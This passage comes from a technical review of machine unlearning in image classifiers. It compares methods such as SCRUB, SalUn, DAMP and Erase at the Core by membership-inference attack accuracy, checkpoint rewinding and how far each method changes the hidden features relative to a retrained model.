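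The result of such an attack should be compared with its result on a retrained model. In the couch experiment, the attack classified 71% of the deleted couches as unseen when run on the retrained model, 29% after fine-tuning and 85% after random labelling, although the last figure varied widely between runs. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, an attack that scored 0.86 on a retrained model scored 0.06 on a model unlearned with Bad Teacher.

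Kurmanji and colleagues used an attack that can pick up errors in either direction. They trained a classifier on the losses of forgotten images and of test images from the same class, so it could learn whether high or low losses gave the forgotten ones away. An accuracy of 50% means the attack does no better than guessing. These are the results after deleting 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class:

| Model | Attack accuracy, ResNet-18 | Attack accuracy, All-CNN |
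| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 54.0% | 48.7% |
| Original | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 75.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Bad Teacher | 59.7% | 77.7% |
| SCRUB | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 58.7% | 54.3% |

On ResNet-18, SCRUB without rewinding made the deleted images easier to identify than they had been before unlearning. Its error on them reached 70% in that run, compared with 30% for the retrained model, so the Streisand effect is the likely explanation. The attack's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the error on the deleted images is too high or too low. The attack was nearly as accurate on the fine-tuned All-CNN, probably because the losses on the deleted images were still too low.

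### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

SCRUB's rewinding step tries to stop the forget error from ending up too high, without the cost of a retrained model:

1. Set aside validation images with the same mix of classes as the forget set.
2. Run SCRUB to the end and save the network after every epoch.
3. Measure the final network's error on the validation images.
4. Go back to the saved network whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

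If the forget error after each of four epochs was 1%, 8%, 31% and 70%, and the final validation error is 28%, the procedure selects the third network. The network never trained on the validation images, so it can only get them right by generalising from other images. A retrained model would have to classify the forget set the same way.

Rewinding is vulnerable because it takes its target error from the final network. If SCRUB has damaged that network's performance on the whole class, the validation error will be too high, and so will the target. In the couch experiment, the error on test couches was 69% after gradient ascent, compared with 50% for the retrained model. Rewinding based on the gradient-ascent network would have aimed for far too much forgetting.

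In the 2023 experiments, rewinding reduced the attack's accuracy on ResNet-18 from 78.0% to 58.7%, close to the retrained model's 54.0%. It didn't change the result in the other three settings, which included deleting a whole class. Kurmanji and colleagues expected rewinding to matter most when the forget set is a small part of a class. The network then still generalises well to that class, so the target error is low and SCRUB easily overshoots it. Rewinding can't help if the forget error is still too low at the end of unlearning, because no saved network has forgotten enough.

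They also ran a much stronger attack, training 256 models and unlearning 10,000 different forget sets from each. For each image, the attack compares the confidence of networks that unlearned it with that of networks that never saw it. SCRUB resisted this attack best. But to save computation, they discarded runs whose forget error was too far from the validation error, instead of rewinding. The result therefore supports matching the two errors but doesn't test how well rewinding picks a checkpoint.

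### One checkpoint for many examples

An unlearned model can match a retrained model's average loss and still have the wrong loss on every example. Suppose the retrained model has a loss of 0.1 on an ordinary cat photograph and 3.1 on an unusual one. An unlearned model with a loss of 1.6 on both has the same average, but an attacker who knows what loss to expect on each photograph can identify both as deleted.

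Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built attacks tailored to each example and tried them on several methods, including SCRUB. These attacks were much stronger than the usual ones, which apply the same rule to every example. Some forgotten examples became safer after unlearning, while others became more exposed. Networks unlearn different examples at different speeds, so no single checkpoint suits them all. A simple attempt to choose a separate stopping point for each example didn't improve privacy. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that tests on randomly chosen examples can miss much of this risk because they ignore how strongly the network memorised each one.

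Later measurements of SCRUB don't all show excess forgetting. *SMI* (2026) estimates that SCRUB actually forgets 62% to 78% of the forget set, compared with 55% to 69% for fine-tuning and 90% to 94% for retraining. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tracks SCRUB epoch by epoch. On CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy stayed at about 83% for 20 epochs, then fell for the forget set. In another run, it fell early and later rose slightly. The choice of checkpoint therefore affects how vulnerable the model is to the attack, but the latest checkpoint isn't always the most vulnerable.

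Deletion can also reduce the privacy of people whose data is retained. Hayes and colleagues found that SCRUB and one other method increased privacy leakage for more than half of the retained examples. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) proposes one possible reason. After a network unlearned 5% of CIFAR-10, its predictions changed less on retained images than on images it had never seen. Someone who can compare the network before and after deletion could use this difference to guess which images were in the training set. Retraining would probably produce a similar difference, so this leak isn't necessarily a sign of over-unlearning.

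### Are the hidden layers to blame?

None of these experiments compares how far a layer moved with how much damage followed. Dolgova and Stich used hidden features to decide which images were close to each other, but they didn't measure how far unlearning moved those features. The OU@ε score compares output probabilities, and the privacy attacks above use losses, confidences or other outputs.

*Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) comes closer by linking leftover memory to privacy. The more accuracy a network regained on the forgotten images after brief further training, the more easily the paper's attack identified those images, with a correlation of 0.87. However, this result concerns traces that unlearning left behind, measured by accuracy instead of by how much any layer moved.

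Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, offer a theoretical link. They prove that if a weight update moves the features of a forgotten input by a distance m, the features of another input at a distance r from it must move by at least

m − L · r · ‖Δθ‖

where ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the update and L limits how quickly the network's sensitivity to its weights varies between inputs. With m = 2 and L‖Δθ‖ = 1, a neighbour at a distance of 0.5 moves by at least 1.5, while one at a distance of 2 or more may not move at all. This holds for any small update, including a correct one, and it doesn't show that the movement makes the neighbour's prediction worse.

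Unlearning can harm neighbours of the deleted data without changing the hidden layers. In Dolgova and Stich's linear regression, the features are fixed and only their weights change. The same can happen in the head of a deep network, where a step on one image changes another image's scores in proportion to the overlap of their last-layer features. So if only the head had changed, we would still expect more damage to images that are more similar in the last hidden layer.

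Earlier results also suggest that how much a network changes internally is only weakly related to how much accuracy it loses. Xu and colleagues' language models lost accuracy on retained text after one unlearning request, although their CKA scores barely changed. Andreou and colleagues' vision transformer kept its test accuracy even though its weights ended up far from those of the retrained model.

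## Experiments that constrain or repair the features

If excess change in the hidden layers causes damage, keeping the features fixed during unlearning should prevent some of it, and correcting them afterwards should undo some of it. Experiments that do this provide stronger evidence than a correlation between feature change and damage, because the researchers control how much the features change. Other researchers have tested the opposite idea, that the standard methods change the hidden layers too little, by changing more of them.

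### Holding retained features still

Qin and colleagues designed residual feature alignment on the assumption that unlearning shifts intermediate features too far. Their measurements for one CIFAR-10 class support this only for gradient ascent, which moved the features of retained images by 2.76, compared with 1.92 for retraining. Fine-tuning, Bad Teacher and SCRUB moved them less than retraining did, by 0.81 to 1.42.

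The method freezes the original weights and adds a small side branch to each chosen layer:

x_k = W x_{k−1} + B A x_{k−1}

Here x_k is the list of features that layer k computes, W holds the frozen weights, and B and A are the thin, trainable matrices used in the LoRA technique. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 weights, while B and A together have 8,192 at the rank of 8 that Qin and colleagues used. B starts at zero, so the branch adds nothing at first and the network begins as an exact copy of the original.

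Training then gives the output of each branch one of two targets:

- For a retained image, the target is zero, which keeps the original features.
- For a forget-set image, the target is the average features of the retained images in the batch minus the image's own original features.

For example, if the retained images average (2, 3) and a cat photograph has the features (6, 1), the branch should output (−4, 2), which moves the cat to the average. At the network's output, retained images keep their true labels, and forget-set images get the average prediction on retained images as their target. The total loss is

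L = (γ/m) · L_features + (1 − γ) · L_output

where m is the number of layers and γ sets how much the feature targets count. After training, the developer can add BA to W, so the final network is no larger than the original.

Neither feature target comes from a retrained model. Meeting the zero target perfectly would leave the retained features exactly as far from the retrained model's as they were at the start. The average target is too strong for sample unlearning. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the retrained ResNet-18 still classified 96.9% of the deleted images correctly, so it can't have given them all the same features. With residual feature alignment, accuracy on those images was 97.7% after one epoch and 90.6% after two, so the close match to retraining depended on stopping after one.

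### What the constraint changed

Varying the loss weight γ is the most direct test of whether feature movement does harm. When Qin and colleagues raised γ, the features stayed closer to the original model's, roughly in proportion, but accuracy on retained and test images hardly changed. The extra movement at low γ therefore did no visible damage. However, all the runs used small side branches and frozen weights, so the features changed only mildly. A constraint might still help gradient ascent, where the features can move much further.

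In sample unlearning, a larger γ also lowered forget-set accuracy considerably, because it strengthened the pull towards the average. But in class unlearning, a larger γ raised forget-set accuracy only slightly.

The method worked across a wide range of learning rates. Between 0.00001 and 0.0005, accuracy on the forgotten class's training images ranged only from 0.76% to 0.02%, and accuracy on retained test images from 95.6% to 95.0%. Qin and colleagues credit the feature constraint for this. Another possible reason is that all the targets are finite, so the loss has no term that training can push toward infinity, as gradient ascent does.

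The LoRA, PiSSA and DoRA versions compared earlier differ in their side branches. PiSSA starts the branch from the strongest directions in W, and DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately. The table gives the distances for the forgotten class's training images. On retained images, the LoRA version only matched the do-nothing baseline of 2.32. The angle between each version's movement and that of retraining is calculated with the law of cosines, and is only approximate because feature distance adds up absolute differences.

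| Version | Distance from original | Distance from retrained | Approximate angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, left alone | 0 | 2.52 | – |
| PiSSA | 0.81 | 2.09 | 50° |
| LoRA | 1.20 | 2.40 | 70° |
| DoRA | 2.19 | 3.42 | 93° |

LoRA brought the forgotten images' features about 5% closer to the retrained model's, but on test images of the same class the distance rose from 2.17 to 2.32. The method limits how far the features move but does little to bring them closer to the retrained model's. PiSSA beat the do-nothing baseline on all four sets of images, with a forget accuracy of 1.1% instead of 0.5%, and looks like the better version by the retraining standard. Qin and colleagues don't give the distance between two retrained models, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap any method could have closed.

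A small feature distance doesn't guarantee a working model either. When Qin and colleagues removed a topic from DistilGPT2, a small language model, its features on retained text ended up 0.73 away from the retrained model's after gradient ascent and 3.06 away after fine-tuning. Yet gradient ascent ruined the model's predictions, while fine-tuning kept them close to the retrained model's.

### Which layers have to change

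Qin and colleagues tested which layers matter by putting the side branches in only the early, middle or late layers of a ResNet-18, or in all of them. Branches in the late layers alone worked about as well as branches in all layers, by both accuracy and activation distance. Branches in the early layers alone worked less well.

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, studied where the change arises without restrictions. They started from SalUn, which trains on the forget set with random wrong labels and on the retain set, updating the weights with the largest forget-set gradients. They compared this selection with an equally large random one and with updating every weight.

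All three versions stopped predicting the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, and the choice of weights made no measurable difference to how easily the class could be found in their features. A classifier that compared each image's features with the average features of five examples from the forgotten class recognised 93% to 94% of that class's images when it used these versions' features, and 41.5% when it used a retrained model's.

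Habbati and colleagues attribute this to where the gradients are largest. Before unlearning, they measured the forget-set loss gradient, which gradient ascent follows in its first step. ResNet-18's head and the last two of its four blocks accounted for about 92% of the gradient's squared length on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100.

Those parts also hold about 94% of the weights, so the imbalance is smaller than it sounds. The first convolution and the first two blocks have 6% of the weights but received 8% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 19% on CIFAR-100. Per weight, gradient ascent's first step therefore pushes these early layers slightly harder than the average layer. With the random-label loss that SalUn uses, the later parts received about 99% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100, so the early layers received less than in proportion to their weights on CIFAR-10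 but more on CIFAR-100.

The features changed mainly in the last block. The CKA between the original and unlearned models stayed high through the first three blocks and then dropped, so random labelling combined with training on retained data left the early features largely intact, as one would expect of retraining. Habbati and colleagues didn't make the same layer-by-layer comparison with a retrained model, but where similarity is close to 1, any change beyond what retraining would cause must be small, at least in the strong features that dominate CKA.

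They then froze the last block and the head, so that only the earlier layers could change:

| Model | Forget accuracy | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 | Five-example test, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early layers only | 0–4% | 96.8% | 92.2% | 59.0% |
| SalUn | 0% | 98.0% | 92.5% | 25.5% |
| Retrained | 0% | 91.8% | 87.4% | 25.4% |

The linear probe is a new classifier trained on the frozen features, and its columns give the share of the forgotten class that the probe recognised. Changing only the early layers stopped the network from predicting the class, while accuracy on retained classes stayed at the retrained model's level. So a change in early layers doesn't necessarily damage the rest of the network. However, tripling the learning rate lowered accuracy on retained classes by three to six percentage points on CIFAR-100.

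Changing the early layers worked better here than in the experiment by Qin and colleagues, possibly because Habbati and colleagues let every early-layer weight change and trained for longer. On CIFAR-100, their early-layer version typically needed two or three epochs, while SalUn needed one.

On CIFAR-100, SalUn also matched the retrained model almost exactly on the five-example test but not on the linear probe. Scores on the five-example test can differ only a little between models, since even an untrained network scored 22.4%.

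### Changing more layers on purpose

Some researchers conclude from such probes that unlearning should reach further into the network. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, attach small extra networks after the first three of ResNet-50's four stages. At each of these points and at the last hidden layer, one loss keeps retained images correctly classified and another makes forgotten images resemble retained ones. The second loss is

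−mean log exp(z_i · z_j / 0.07)

where z_i and z_j are the features of a forgotten and a retained image, scaled to length 1. The logarithm and the exponential cancel, so this is just the average cosine similarity with its sign reversed, divided by 0.07. It is lowest when every forgotten image points in the average direction of the retained ones, so its target is similar to that of residual feature alignment. The main difference is that Lee and colleagues leave the original weights free to change. The four points have weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, from early to late.

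As in Kim and colleagues' work, the forgotten classes were either 100 random ImageNet classes or the 100 most similar to the birds in CUB. The table gives the similarity (CKA) to the original model on test images of the forgotten classes, and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on bird species. Contrastive unlearning applies a similar loss to only one layer.

| Model | CKA, random classes | Bird accuracy | CKA, bird-like classes | Bird accuracy |
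| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 43.0% | 1 | 43.0% |
| Retrained | 0.862 | 40.9% | 0.787 | 22.8% |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.695 | 50.4% | 0.847 | 46.7% |
| Erase at the Core | 0.387 | 45.0% | 0.779 | 45.5% |

When the forgotten classes were chosen at random, Erase at the Core changed the features far more than retraining did. Its Information Difference Index was still within 0.051 of the ideal value of zero, so the late layers contained about the right amount of information about which images belonged to the forgotten classes. The excess change was mostly in other aspects of the features. It may have slightly reduced accuracy on retained test images, which was 73.8%, compared with 75.5% for contrastive unlearning and 77.6% for retraining.

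With the bird-like classes, the network's CKA to the original was almost the same as the retrained model's, so its features had changed by about the right amount. But the network could tell birds apart slightly better than the original, while retraining cut this ability nearly in half, so the features had changed in a different direction than under retraining. Lee and colleagues don't report CKA to the retrained model, which would have directly measured how similar the two models' features were.

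The combined score used to rank methods, like the score of Le and colleagues, rewards any decrease in similarity to the original model. On the random classes, Erase at the Core scores 86, while the retrained model would score only 57. SalUn also scores higher than the retrained model, at 60, although it classified just 40% of the retained training images correctly.

Removing the extra networks made the features move less overall, with a CKA of 0.631 to the original, but unexpectedly lowered the index to −0.233, meaning that the features contained less information about the forgotten classes than retraining would leave. More movement therefore doesn't always mean more forgetting. Reversing the layer weights, so that early layers counted most, lowered the CKA to 0.335 and moved the index further from zero, to an absolute value of 0.328. Accuracy on retained test images rose slightly, to 74.3%.

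### Smaller edits in early layers

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, edit the weights directly, without any training. Their method, DAMP, works as follows at each layer:

1. Average the features of each class.
2. Subtract from the forgotten class's average whatever a weighted sum of the retained averages can reproduce, and scale the remainder to length 1. Call this direction q.
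3. Replace the next layer's weights W with W(I − α q qᵀ), which makes that layer less sensitive to q.

Suppose a layer has features for fur, wheels and pointed ears. The average activations are (4, 0, 0) for dogs, (0, 4, 0) for trucks and (4, 0, 3) for cats. The dog average accounts for the cats' fur, so only the ears remain, and q is (0, 0, 1). With α = 1 the next layer's ear weights become zero, and with α = 0.16 they shrink by 16%, while the fur weights don't change in either case.

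The strength of each edit depends on the layer:

α = (2a − 1) · (layer number / number of layers)

Here a is a linear classifier's accuracy at separating forgotten from retained images at that layer, and the method sets α to zero if a is below one half. For example, α is 0.16 at the first of five layers if a is 0.9 there, and 0.90 at the last layer if a is 0.95. The smaller α in early layers fits the expectation that early filters serve every class. However, the last and strongest edit acts on the head, so part of the forgetting happens there and not in the hidden layers.

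On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10, DAMP reached 92.4% accuracy on retained classes and 0% on the forgotten one, the same as retraining. Hatami and colleagues also compared how differently each network represented the two images in each pair, and DAMP's pattern looked closer to the retrained model's than the other methods' patterns did. They used a single random seed, so the comparison doesn't show how much two retrained networks would differ.

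Accuracy alone can't show that the edits to hidden layers helped. In the supplement to the DAMP paper, Hatami and colleagues removed nine CIFAR-10 classes one after another. Blocking the forgotten classes at the output kept retained accuracy within half a percentage point of DAMP's in every round. A baseline labelled gradient ascent, but using the NegGrad+ loss, had 43.5% retained accuracy after the first class was removed, compared with 89.2% for retraining. A distillation method that pushes predictions for forgotten images towards equal class probabilities left the network still recognising 52.3% of the first class, perhaps partly because its temperature of 4 weakened the push.

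The evidence that early layers need smaller edits is thin. When Hatami and colleagues used a single strength for all layers, retained accuracy varied by only about three percentage points across strengths from 0 to 1.5. In some experiments they also raised α by hand, adding 3.0 to every value for a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet. This put α between 3 and 4 at every layer, so the early edits were no longer much smaller than the late ones. The edit multiplies a layer's sensitivity to q by 1 − α, so an α of 3.1 reverses the sensitivity and more than doubles it.

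### Telling missing features from extra ones

An experiment that corrects the direction of change first has to identify which features are wrong. Dolgova and colleagues do this by comparing groups of 20 networks. They apply principal component analysis to each network's last hidden layer features on a shared set of images. Each component gives one number per image, and components from several networks whose numbers follow a similar pattern count as one feature. As with CKA, this works even if the networks arrange their features differently.

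For each feature t in a reference group, they look for the most strongly correlated component in the other group. If that correlation is ρ_t and the threshold for a full match is c, the penalty is

d_t = √(1 − min(1, ρ_t/c)²)

and the discrepancy weights the penalties by the strength w_t of each feature:

D = √( Σ w_t² d_t² / Σ w_t² )

D measures features missing from the unlearned networks when the retrained networks are the reference, and extra features that retraining would not have produced when the unlearned networks are the reference. For example, suppose retrained networks have a fur feature of strength 3 and a wheel feature of strength 1. If the unlearned networks match the fur feature fully but reach 0.6 of the threshold for the wheels, the penalty for the wheels is 0.8 and D is 0.25. If they match the wheels fully but reach 0.6 of the threshold for the fur, D is 0.76.

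CKA can't distinguish missing features from extra ones because it gives a single symmetric score. Comparing single networks can also mislead. On ResNet-56, retrained networks differed so much from one another that the CKA between a retrained model and one unlearned with AMUN, an adversarial method, was as high as the CKA between two retrained models. The discrepancy, in turn, doesn't penalize a matched feature even if its strength is wrong.

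### Eight methods and a set of flowers

Dolgova and colleagues removed one class from each of CIFAR-100's 20 groups of similar classes, or 20% of the training data. They used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, and tested eight methods, including fine-tuning and NegGrad+ but not plain gradient ascent, Bad Teacher or SCRUB. Then they froze each network's hidden layers and trained a new head to classify the flowers in Flowers-102. The discrepancy in the table measures the retrained networks' features that were missing on these flower images. Representation unlearning changes the hidden features directly. LTD comes from Dolgova and Stich.

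| Model | Accuracy on forgotten classes | Missing-feature discrepancy | Accuracy on flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 0% | 0 | 90.3% |
| Original | about 100% | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence unlearning | 100% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| LTD | 0% | 0.099 | 85.5% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
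| AMUN | 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.0% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

None of the eight methods achieved a lower discrepancy than the original model's 0.049. Influence unlearning came close only because it forgot nothing. The other seven were missing more of the retrained networks' features than the original model was, and all seven had lower flower accuracy. Across the eight methods, the correlation between discrepancy and flower accuracy is about −0.89, although NegGrad+ had higher accuracy than its discrepancy would suggest.

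Unlike the gentle version that left networks almost unchanged, fine-tuning here removed the forgotten classes almost completely. However, accuracy on the retain set fell to 94.1%, compared with 100% for retraining, and the network lost many useful features. In a separate comparison, NegGrad+ differed from retraining mostly in missing features, which Dolgova and colleagues interpreted as a sign of over-suppression.

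The new-head test also shows that the hidden layers had to change very little to match the retrained model's accuracy. When Dolgova and colleagues trained a new head on the retain set alone, every method scored 0% on the forgotten classes. Influence unlearning left the features almost unchanged and reached 70.3% on all test images, compared with 70.8% for retraining, 68.8% for NegGrad+ and 66.7% for fine-tuning.

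Leaving the features alone becomes a problem if someone later trains the network on the forgotten classes again. Dolgova and colleagues trained another new head on the retain set plus half of the forget set, then measured accuracy on the whole forget set. The original model and influence unlearning behaved differently from the rest, probably because their features still made the forgotten classes easy to recover. Among the other methods, those with a larger combined discrepancy tended to have a larger gap from the retrained model. Representation unlearning came closest to the retrained model on the ordinary accuracies, but it had the largest discrepancy on the forget set and one of the largest gaps after relearning.

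Dolgova and colleagues found similar mismatches in ResNet-56, including when they removed only the 4.64% of images in which a blue or green border revealed the type of object. But on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, most methods kept the features close to the original model's.

### Putting the right features back

Dolgova and colleagues tested whether the mismatch causes these differences by correcting it in networks unlearned with SalUn, LTD, AMUN and NegGrad+. They paired each unlearned network with a retrained one from the same seed. They restored a missing feature by copying its values for every image from the retrained network and adding them as a new feature. They removed an extra feature by subtracting its component from the unlearned network's features. They made these corrections in four steps, each covering about a quarter of the discrepancy, and trained a new head after each.

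Restoring missing features recovered most of the accuracy SalUn had lost on flowers and on a dataset of pet breeds, and much of what NegGrad+ had lost. After partial relearning, correcting both kinds of mismatch brought all four methods closer to retraining. The result also held on forget-set images that Dolgova and colleagues had not used to choose the corrections.

The control for the flower and pet tests is weak. It added random features instead of the missing ones, but each random feature was a weighted sum of features that the unlearned network already had. A linear head can already compute such sums, so the random features gave it no new information. The restored features came from another, well-trained network, and might have helped even if they weren't the ones that unlearning had lost. A stronger control would add features from the retrained network that the unlearned network already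 matched.

The relearning results are more convincing. For SalUn, removing the extra features and adding random ones narrowed the gap less than adding the missing ones did. For AMUN, the random replacements widened the gap, while the correct ones narrowed it. So the benefit didn't come just from removing features or from the size of the change to the network.

Developers can't use this correction as an unlearning method because it requires a retrained model, and unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. It also covers only the last hidden layer, and Dolgova and colleagues tried to repair only one of the five standard methods, NegGrad+.
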